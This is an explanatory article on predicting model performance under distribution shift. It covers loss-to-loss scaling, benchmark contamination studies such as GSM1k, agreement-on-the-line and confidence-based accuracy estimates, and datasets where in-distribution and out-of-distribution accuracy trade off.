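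The team used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Each training set-up had 200 to 800 checkpoints, from models of several sizes. The team first estimated E_x and E_y from how the losses fell with model size and the number of training tokens, then fitted K and κ. The law fitted well overall, though less closely for some models early in training, when losses were high.

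### Changing one factor at a time

The team trained versions of Mamba and Llama (a transformer) on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources). They also included models released by other groups. The benchmarks were nine sets of questions on common sense, science and other subjects. They then compared models that differed in one factor and were otherwise as similar as possible.

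They measured each factor's effect as the area between the two fitted curves from 0 to 2 bits per byte on the horizontal axis. Bits per byte is the loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, so models that split text into tokens differently can be compared.

| Factor changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length (how much text the model reads at once) | 0.02 |
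| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer (how the model splits text) | 0.01 |

Averaged over the two-unit interval, changing the data moved the curve by 0.11 bits per byte, and no other factor moved it by more than about 0.01. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. These results agree with what Fang and colleagues found for CLIP.

The losses of six of the team's models show the pattern more directly. Each model has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens.

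| Pretraining data | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

Llama and Mamba process text in very different ways, yet they have similar losses after training on the same data. They differ more on some individual benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, the Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had losses of 5.73 and 5.27. No training set is best on every benchmark, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern for CLIP's training sources. C4, for example, gives the lowest loss on HellaSwag, where the model has to continue a description of an everyday event, but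 the highest on MMLU.

Which training data looks more robust can depend on which text is used to measure loss on the horizontal axis. One Mamba model trained on C4 has a higher loss on FineWeb-Edu text than a model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu (3.39 against 2.98), but a lower loss on HellaSwag (3.03 against 3.10). With FineWeb-Edu text on the axis, C4 therefore seems to transfer better. But a slightly larger Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a higher loss on C4 text than that C4 model (3.66 against 3.25) and a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag (3.01 against 3.03), so with C4 text on the axis, FineWeb-Edu seems to transfer better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their plots with C4 on the axis and again found a separate curve for each collection, which supports their main claim. But the curves can't be used to rank the collections by robustness without the kind of correction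 that Shi's team introduced.

Some released models also deviated from the expected curve in the tokenizer comparison. Unlike the team's own models, they used the same weights to read and predict tokens. The researchers suspected this was the cause but did not test it, so training choices outside the table may matter too.

### From loss to accuracy

A loss-to-loss curve doesn't predict how many questions a model will get right. The benchmark loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the other options. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 5% to 10%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.3, but the model still gets the question wrong if another option has a probability of 12%.

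Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss there followed the power law as closely as elsewhere. Loss can therefore reveal progress long before accuracy does. Two models with equal benchmark losses may also differ in accuracy, and a gap between two curves doesn't measure effective robustness in percentage points.

Scale is another limit. The largest model the team trained had 420 million parameters, and the largest released model had 20 billion, much smaller than the OPT-175B in the question-answering study. All of them learned by next-token prediction. Current assistants are also trained on instructions and rewards, which could move a model off the curve much as fine-tuning moved CLIP towards the ImageNet line. The results are therefore good evidence about pretraining data at modest scale, but weak evidence about current assistants.

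### Rebuilding a benchmark to find memorised answers

Another approach measures accuracy again, using the method that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems, all of which people wrote without help from language models. The team kept the set private.

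A rebuilt test is informative only if it is as hard as the original, a condition ImageNetV2 had trouble meeting. The team matched GSM1k to the original test on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They then mixed one new problem with four old ones and asked people to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so GSM1k seems, if anything, slightly easier.

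A model that had learned only general arithmetic should therefore score about the same on both sets and lie near the diagonal. Memorising answers from the old test raises a model's score on that test, which moves it to the right. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such problems and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the old test. It scores 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70% on the old test and 60% on the new one, ten points below the diagonal.

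This is why the diagonal is a better baseline here than a line fitted to the models. If every model had memorised the same quarter, all of them would satisfy

new score = (old score − 25%) / 0.75,

which is a perfect straight line. No model would be below it, and the fit would give no hint of contamination.

The largest drop in accuracy was about eight points, and almost every tested version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, scored about the same on the old and new problems. Models whose accuracy dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems.

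Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the original test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, whose developers had found a few GSM8k problems in its training data, assigned the test a high probability and showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd assigned it a fairly low probability and had one of the largest drops. Its training used another model's scores for individual solution steps, which may have passed on information about the solutions without the problems themselves. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by choosing the checkpoint with the best benchmark score.

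A position below the line is therefore a reason to investigate, but a model's position can't prove whether the test leaked. Strong models may solve new problems just as well even if they have seen the old ones. The team favoured this explanation for Mistral Large because it was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that its developers had cleaned the data for that model alone.

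When Miller and colleagues plotted scores on SQuAD's public development set against scores on its hidden test set, three models were clearly off the line. This was because their developers had trained them on the development set.

### Contamination in experiments and in current models

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers pretrained dozens of models on text containing a known number of copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. According to the fitted scaling law, a single copy let models reach a lower loss on the test set than unlimited training on clean text could. Scores on the problems rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more.

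Leaked questions also complicate the loss-to-loss curves, because they lower E_y, the minimum loss on the benchmark, and so move the whole curve down. A training set that contains the test can therefore look like one that is good for learning the subject.

By 2026, researchers were finding signs of the problem in much stronger models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that have altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret because two models are too few to establish a trend line and the altered tasks may simply be more difficult.

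The models' own text provides more direct evidence. One task required a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but didn't specify each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden grading program checked. An automatic judge found possible references to hidden rules in 14.3% of the tasks this model attempted, compared with 1.6% for the earlier Kimi K3.

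The same study tested four base models, which were pretrained but not tuned as assistants. After answering one benchmark question, some went on to write out other questions from the test that were not in their prompts, along with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of those in GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

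The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

That penalty is severe, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's ordinary score on GSM8k was 91.2%. Its adjusted score of 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions that it didn't reproduce, so it got about 86% of those right. Either it can solve most of the problems without having memorised them, or it had memorised many more than the strict matching rule detected. Only new questions, like those in GSM1k, could distinguish between these explanations.

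The reversal in rank may not be typical either. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, compares models' answers on original questions, paraphrases and newly generated equivalents. To calibrate the method, the study used 74 versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned under known conditions, some on leaked test questions and some only on legitimate training data. If contamination usually leaves the order unchanged, a leaderboard can still help people choose between models, even when its scores overstate how well those models will do on new questions.

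### Consistency when the wording changes

Users of language models also care whether a model gives the same answer when they phrase a question differently. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews were positive to graduate-level science. They presented each of 100 examples per dataset in 24 ways, varying the phrasing, the number of solved examples, the random characters around the text and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output.

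For example i, let cᵢ be 1 if the model gives equivalent answers in all 24 versions and 0 otherwise. With n examples, consistency is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.05. On the film reviews, every model scored 95% to 97% on accuracy and 81% to 94% on consistency. The researchers concluded that robustness emerges as models master a task and may therefore need less separate study.

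To show that the relation wasn't trivial, it was compared with a model whose 24 answers are independently correct. At 97% accuracy, such a model would get all 24 right only 0.97²⁴ ≈ 48% of the time. But independence is a very weak baseline, since the 24 items are versions of the same question. If a model is instead always right on the questions it knows and gives varying answers to the rest, its consistency equals the share of questions it knows. That share also largely determines its accuracy, so a slope near one follows almost from the definition.

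The close fit also depends on mixing easy and hard datasets. Within a single dataset, accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

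Consistency can also be high when accuracy is very low. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include results from an earlier benchmark with a related measure of robustness. On its questions about financial tables, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of only 4% but the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 0.63.

More importantly, effective robustness usually concerns shifts other than rewording. A survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, separates three properties: performance on changed inputs, consistency between original and changed inputs, and reliability when the change alters the correct answer. The 24 versions keep the meaning the same and test consistency. Ashury-Tahan's team acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to changes in meaning or to strong adversarial attacks.

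XLNet's score dropped from 95.1 on SQuAD to 81.7 on Amazon reviews because the passages and questions were new. Testing its consistency on reworded SQuAD examples would not have revealed this drop, even if it had been perfectly consistent.

It is therefore reasonable to claim that robustness needs less separate study when the change is simple rewording, the task is one that models have nearly mastered, and occasional changes of answer are acceptable. Even on the film reviews, between 6% and 19% of the examples produced at least one different answer. The claim doesn't justify dropping tests on new sources of data, where a model can lose a lot of accuracy despite scoring high on the familiar test.

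When a change to a task changes the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer as before is wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden grading rule that Kimi K3.1 had been stating, and the model kept applying the old rule.

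## Predicting accuracy under shift without labels

Fitting the line between ID and OOD accuracy requires labels for the shifted data, which a deployer often lacks. A wildlife agency that installs cameras in a new forest may have thousands of photos, but someone has to identify the animals in them before the agency can measure its model's accuracy there. Until then, the agency can't tell whether the model has lost two percentage points of accuracy or forty, or whether different models' ID and OOD accuracies follow a line.

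*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using agreement in place of accuracy. Agreement is the share of inputs for which two models give the same answer, so measuring it requires only their predictions.

### Agreement follows the same line

The team evaluated hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. They plotted the OOD agreement between each pair of networks against the pair's ID agreement on the probit scale. On shifts where the networks' OOD and ID accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On shifts where the accuracies were scattered, the agreements were also scattered.

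| Shift | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | R² | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Camera traps | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
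| Tissue slides | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

The accuracy and agreement lines don't always match exactly. On CIFAR-10.2, the difference between their slopes was statistically significant. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, and the agreement line predicts about 80%.

The match between the lines is surprising because accuracy doesn't determine agreement. Two models with 80% accuracy can agree on as little as 60% of a test set, if they never fail on the same input, or on all of it, if their predictions are identical. Earlier research had found that two training runs of the same network agree on ID data about as often as they are right, provided their combined confidence is well calibrated. Baek and colleagues found that the lines also match for pairs with different architectures, whose agreement does not equal their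 accuracy, but they left open why the lines match.

The match between the accuracy and agreement lines seemed specific to neural networks. Older methods such as random forests share the networks' accuracy line, but on CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, their agreements followed different lines.

### From agreement to an estimate

Baek and colleagues turned the finding into two algorithms. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

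1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · probit(ID accuracy) + b).

Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.282, so its estimated OOD probit is 0.8 × 1.282 − 0.3 ≈ 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%.

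ALine-S places every model exactly on the line, so it can't detect a model's effective robustness. ALine-D allows for differences between models by also using each pair's own agreement under shift. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then for any two models f and g,

½ [probit(OOD accuracy of f) + probit(OOD accuracy of g)] = probit(OOD agreement) + a · {½ [probit(ID accuracy of f) + probit(ID accuracy of g)] − probit(ID agreement)}.

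The right-hand side can be calculated without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and ALine-D solves these equations for the models' OOD accuracies by least squares. It needs at least three models, because two models give only one equation with two unknowns.

Suppose the line predicts 70% OOD agreement for every pair that includes the earlier model with an estimate of 77%, but the actual figure is 68%, while all other pairs agree as often as predicted. ALine-D attributes the shortfall to this model and lowers its estimate to 73%.

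ALine-D is likely to underestimate the accuracy of a model that is right on images the other models get wrong, because those correct answers raise its accuracy without raising its agreement with the others. Andreassen and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP is unusually often right where more accurate standard models fail, so a robust model of this kind could be hard to recognise from agreement alone.

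On the eight shifts with a strong linear trend, ALine-D's average error ranged from 0.3 points on microscope images of cells to 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. The error was about five points on the camera traps and tissue slides, where the trend was weak. ALine-S was usually slightly worse, and its error reached 8.3 points on the tissue slides.

A deployer with only one model can use copies saved during its training. With this method, accuracy predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 for a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2 for a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

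Using agreement itself as an estimate of accuracy works less well, with errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same ten shifts. It can still rank models, however. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.979 on the cell images and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, even though the models were poorly calibrated on both.

### Why foundation models strain the method

For the two lines to match, models have to agree less often on shifted data than on ID data. Networks trained from scratch do agree less often, probably because separate runs end with very different weights. Developers often tune a foundation model only lightly, with linear probing or brief full fine-tuning, so the tuned copies stay close to the same pretrained weights and tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Their accuracy falls under shift while their agreement stays high. In the extreme case, the agreement line is the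 diagonal, and ALine-S predicts 90% accuracy for a model whose true OOD accuracy is 77%.

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways to make the copies differ. They started each copy's last layer from different random weights, showed each copy the training data in a different order, or trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. If the true accuracy is 60%, an error of 14.6% is about nine percentage points and an error of 37% is about 22.

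| What differed between copies | CLIP linear probes, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Language models, SQuAD to Amazon reviews | Language models, SQuAD to Reddit | Language models, MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Sample of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

(In MNLI and SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.)

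Only varying the random starting weights reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. The team has no theory for this, but a result from Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests a reason. They found that in logistic regression, starting weights matter only for inputs that contain something absent from the training data. Copies with different starting weights would therefore agree on familiar inputs but could differ on unfamiliar ones. Changing only the order or sample of the data gives every copy the same starting weights, which removes this source of disagreement.

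The result also means that the match isn't limited to classifiers trained as whole networks, since linear probes on CLIP's features showed it too.

Random starting weights helped much less when the team fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights. The error on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 29.4%, versus 33.6% for different data samples and 70.0% for different orderings. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning from a random last layer can distort pretrained features. The set of models that gives the best estimates may therefore not include the model a developer would most want to deploy.

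### Models with different pretraining

Another way to get varied predictions is to use several foundation models. But these models may follow different accuracy lines, as image models pretrained on different data often do, in which case a single agreement line can't describe them all.

Saxena and colleagues did not have this problem on language tasks. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and other models to answer questions and classify text. The models' accuracies fell on one line, and the agreement between models followed it closely. With this mix of models, ALine-D's error was 3.6% on both the Amazon and Reddit questions.

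This seems to conflict with evidence in *LLMs on the Line* that pretraining data shifts a language model's loss curve. But that study compared models' losses without first training them on a task, whereas Saxena's team fine-tuned every model on the same task, which can remove differences that came from pretraining. The team also suspected the models' pretraining texts were more alike than the image collections used for vision models.

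Saxena and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, zero-shot on question answering, without fine-tuning. They found only a weak linear trend in both scores and agreement, and they warn that the method can't reliably predict zero-shot performance. This excludes the common case in which people only prompt a language model.

### When the warning sign fails

No method can estimate accuracy under every possible shift, because the same inputs and predictions are compatible with many different sets of correct labels. But ALine lets users check its main assumption. If the agreements don't lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, the R² for agreement was only 0.23. A deployer could have calculated this without labelling any slides, and would have known not to trust the estimates.

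A strong linear trend in agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are good. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, CLIP probes that differed only in data order had a strong trend, but its slope was wrong. These models would have passed a check for a strong trend, yet their estimates had an average error of 37% on corrupted CIFAR-10.

The cutoff for a strong trend, which the team set at an R² of 0.95, also matters. On 11 shifts with R² values from 0.85 to 0.93, which would count as a good fit in many fields, ALine-D's errors ranged from 22% to 74%. On Camelyon17, R² was even lower for these models, at 0.59, but the error was only 10%. A low R² is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't indicate how large the error will be.

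Shared mistakes are another problem, because two models that give the same wrong answer still agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared mistakes were more common between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. If a shift makes shared mistakes more common, agreement falls less than accuracy, and accuracy estimates based on agreement will be too high.

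*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer options also affect agreement. Suppose two models each have 70% accuracy and fail independently on ten-option questions. If their wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine options, they agree 50% of the time. If every question has one tempting wrong option that both models choose whenever they fail, they agree 58% of the time. New questions with more tempting wrong options could therefore raise agreement without any change in accuracy.

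Saxena and colleagues advise against using agreement as the only signal. Labelling even a small random sample provides an independent check. With 200 labelled images and a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error is about three points, small enough to reveal many of the failures above. Methods that need no labels are most useful when even a small sample is expensive to label, or when a deployer must monitor many sites.

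### Estimates from a model's confidence

Confidence-based methods need only one model, labelled ID data to calibrate it, and unlabelled shifted data. They use the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Three of them are common:

- Average confidence takes the mean of these probabilities on the shifted data as the estimated accuracy.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence.
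- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the threshold at which the share of ID examples below it equals the ID error rate. The share of shifted examples above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model has 90% ID accuracy and its average confidence falls from 92% on ID data to 80% on shifted data. Average confidence gives an estimate of 80% and DoC gives 78%. If 10% of the ID examples and 25% of the shifted ones are below ATC's threshold, ATC gives 75%. All three estimates will be too high if the model stays confident when it is wrong.

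ATC was the strongest of these methods in Baek and colleagues' tests. It beat ALine-D on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.1 points against 2.1, but its error was about 12 points on both the camera traps and the tissue slides. It was also less accurate for models with low OOD accuracy. ALine-D was the most accurate method on the tissue slides, but average confidence was slightly better on the camera traps.

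For fine-tuned foundation models, the best method depended on the task. On the Amazon questions, ATC's estimation error was 24.4% and ALine-D's was 3.6%. The confidence-based methods estimated exact matches with the correct answer because they have no simple version for F1. On ImageNetV2, ATC did better, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. On several corrupted versions of ImageNet where the agreement trend was weak, ATC's errors were 13% to 17%, while ALine-D's were at least 50%.

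### Learning where a model is right

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities. The conversion discards some information, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the raw scores.

ALSA places reference points, called anchors, in the space of possible scores. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct. The method learns the anchors' positions, strengths and ranges from labelled ID data. It then averages the estimated chances over the unlabelled shifted data. If a prediction is far from every anchor, ALSA treats it as a random guess.

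ALSA needs the same data as the confidence-based methods, plus access to the logits. The table gives average errors, in points, for ALSA's main version, for ATC, and for COT, which compares the distributions of predicted and true labels.

| Shift | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 to corrupted images | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
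| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews, first shifted set | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Office objects, between image sources | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA avoided very large errors. Its error stayed below eight points on every image and text shift, while each competing method's error exceeded ten on at least one. It wasn't the most accurate method on corrupted images or ImageNetV2, and it tended to overestimate accuracy under extreme corruption.

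The comparison may favour ALSA, because Liu and colleagues made class sizes unequal in several training sets, and ALSA is meant partly to handle such differences. They did not compare ALSA with ALine. They tested only fairly small models, such as ResNet-18 and DistilBERT, so it isn't clear how well ALSA works for large foundation models.

### Ranking models before any shifted data exist

All of these methods need inputs from the new setting. Mahbub and Biswas (2026) try to do without them in *STAMP*, but their method ranks models without estimating their accuracy.

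STAMP compares a model's outputs on matched pairs of ID images with its outputs on random pairs. A matched pair can be two X-rays of the same patient or two ImageNet photos from the same class. The score is

1 − (average squared distance between outputs for matched pairs) / (average squared distance for random pairs).

If the average squared distances are 0.2 for matched pairs and 1.0 for random pairs, the score is 0.8. A high score means the model's output depends mostly on the patient or class and little on incidental details of the image.

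The preprint covers 44 chest X-ray models and 27 ImageNet models. On three of the four external X-ray datasets, the rank correlation between STAMP and performance was 0.84 to 0.86. On the fourth, which tests only for pneumonia, it was 0.31, but rose to 0.66 when the score used only the model's pneumonia output. Across five shifted ImageNet tests, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.98.

Ordinary ID performance ranked the X-ray models about as well as STAMP did. Its average correlation over the four datasets was 0.727, compared with 0.715 for STAMP. Measuring ID performance requires labelled ID data, but most developers already have it, and STAMP itself uses class labels to pair the ImageNet photos. STAMP adds value by separating models with similar ID performance. On one of the X-ray datasets, its correlation was still 0.55 after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ID performance.

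They also report that STAMP ranked the X-ray models much better than ATC (0.38) or agreement-on-the-line (0.32). The ranking used AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a disease above one without it. A model can order patients well and still misdiagnose many of them, so the comparison doesn't show that ATC and agreement-on-the-line estimate accuracy poorly.

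## Shifts and subgroups where higher accuracy does not carry over

Choosing a model by its ID accuracy works only if that accuracy carries over to the new setting. On some datasets, models with equal ID accuracy perform very differently under shift, and sometimes the more accurate model does worse. A dataset with a strong overall trend can also contain a large group of examples on which the trend reverses.

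### Equal accuracy, different results at a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue patches from five hospitals, which models classify as tumour or normal. Miller and colleagues found that models with equal in-distribution accuracy could score anywhere from chance to 95% on patches from a new hospital.

Differences in architecture can't fully explain this spread. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined ten networks with the same architecture, DenseNet-121, that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. The networks had similar ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy varied.

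Researchers call the likely cause underspecification, which means that the training data don't determine which features a model should use. Suppose a model can recognise tumour patches either by the shape of the cells or by a colour that happens to accompany tumours in the training slides. Two networks could rely on these features to different degrees and still have the same ID accuracy. If the colour is unrelated to tumours at the new hospital, the network that relies more on cell shape will do much better there.

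Effective robustness is hard to interpret on a dataset like this because a model's random seed can put it well above or below the line. A gain from a new training method means little unless it persists across many seeds.

### When ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

Teney's team then looked for models whose ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions. They froze all but the last layer of each of the ten networks and retrained that layer from random weights, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the training data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. The retraining seed made little difference, but across different numbers of passes, higher ID accuracy usually went with lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and for some networks the pattern was visible only in enlarged plots.

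To cover a wider range of accuracies, the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together and penalised them for being alike. The training loss was

classification loss + λ · (sum of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ over all training images and all pairs of classifiers i and j).

∇gᵢ is the gradient of classifier i's highest class score with respect to the network's features, so it shows which features would change that score most. The dot product is large when two classifiers depend on the same features. Minimising the sum pushes the classifiers to depend on different features, and λ, which the team set to 10, controls how strongly.

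The trade-off was much clearer among the resulting classifiers. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy continued to improve. A developer who selected the classifier with the highest ID accuracy would therefore miss the one that worked best at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues repeated the search on five other datasets, using standard training methods without the diversity penalty. They recorded accuracy after every pass through the data.

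| Task | Shift | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting research abstracts into 172 categories | Different time period | Clear trade-off |
| Telling two kinds of bird apart (Waterbirds) | Usual backgrounds reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst-performing group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, very small with linear probing |
| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | Different time period | Mostly positive, with a slight trade-off among the best models |
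| Predicting hospital readmission | Different time period | Mostly positive |

The abstracts are the strongest example in the table because nobody designed their shift to defeat a particular shortcut. Waterbirds, by contrast, is a synthetic dataset built to reverse the link between bird and background. Waterbirds and CivilComments also use accuracy on the worst-performing group instead of average OOD accuracy, so they don't directly contradict a linear relationship between average accuracies.

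The trade-off on Camelyon17 can also be avoided. Methods that use extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in Teney's experiments. Teney's team acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how common such trade-offs are.

### How a narrow selection of models hides the trade-off

A large earlier study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues found several relations between ID and OOD accuracy but no trade-off. Teney's team showed how the choice of models could explain why no trade-off appeared. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a nearly vertical line because ID accuracy was similar while OOD accuracy varied widely, as in Wenzel's results for Camelyon17.

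This plot hides the trade-off because it fixes the number of passes, which removes the variation that revealed it. The plot also combines networks with different overall OOD accuracy, which obscures the smaller changes within each network. Testing more architectures may not help, because different architectures can learn much the same features.

Selecting models by ID accuracy causes the same problem. The team cites a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. All the methods scored 98–99% on the ID test, which left almost no range for observing a trend.

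This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues' broader results, which covered models at many stages of training and with widely varying accuracy. But a linear trend across thousands of models doesn't rule out a small reversal among the few most accurate ones, which developers are most likely to choose between.

### Searching for a reversed subset

Average OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy while accuracy on a subgroup falls, even across a broad selection of models. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On 30% of the shifted images their accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%, and on the rest they are 50%, 70% and 90%. Their overall OOD accuracies are 53%, 64% and 75%, so the overall trend is positive, although the model with the highest overall accuracy is the least accurate on 30% of the images.

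Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
2. Record the results in a matrix Z with a row for each model and a column for each shifted example. Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if not.
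3. Give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Model i's accuracy on the selected examples is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the examples.

For a subset of S examples, the fourth step minimises

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on selected examples) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

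The correlation is the Pearson correlation, computed from accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the team let the weights take fractional values and adjusted them by gradient descent. The weights ended close to 0 or 1.

The fifth step guards against a simple form of overfitting, since with enough images one could always find some that a particular set of accurate models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose the method's settings and 20% to compute the reported correlations. Random errors would not have recurred in the last group.

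### Chest X-rays and other datasets

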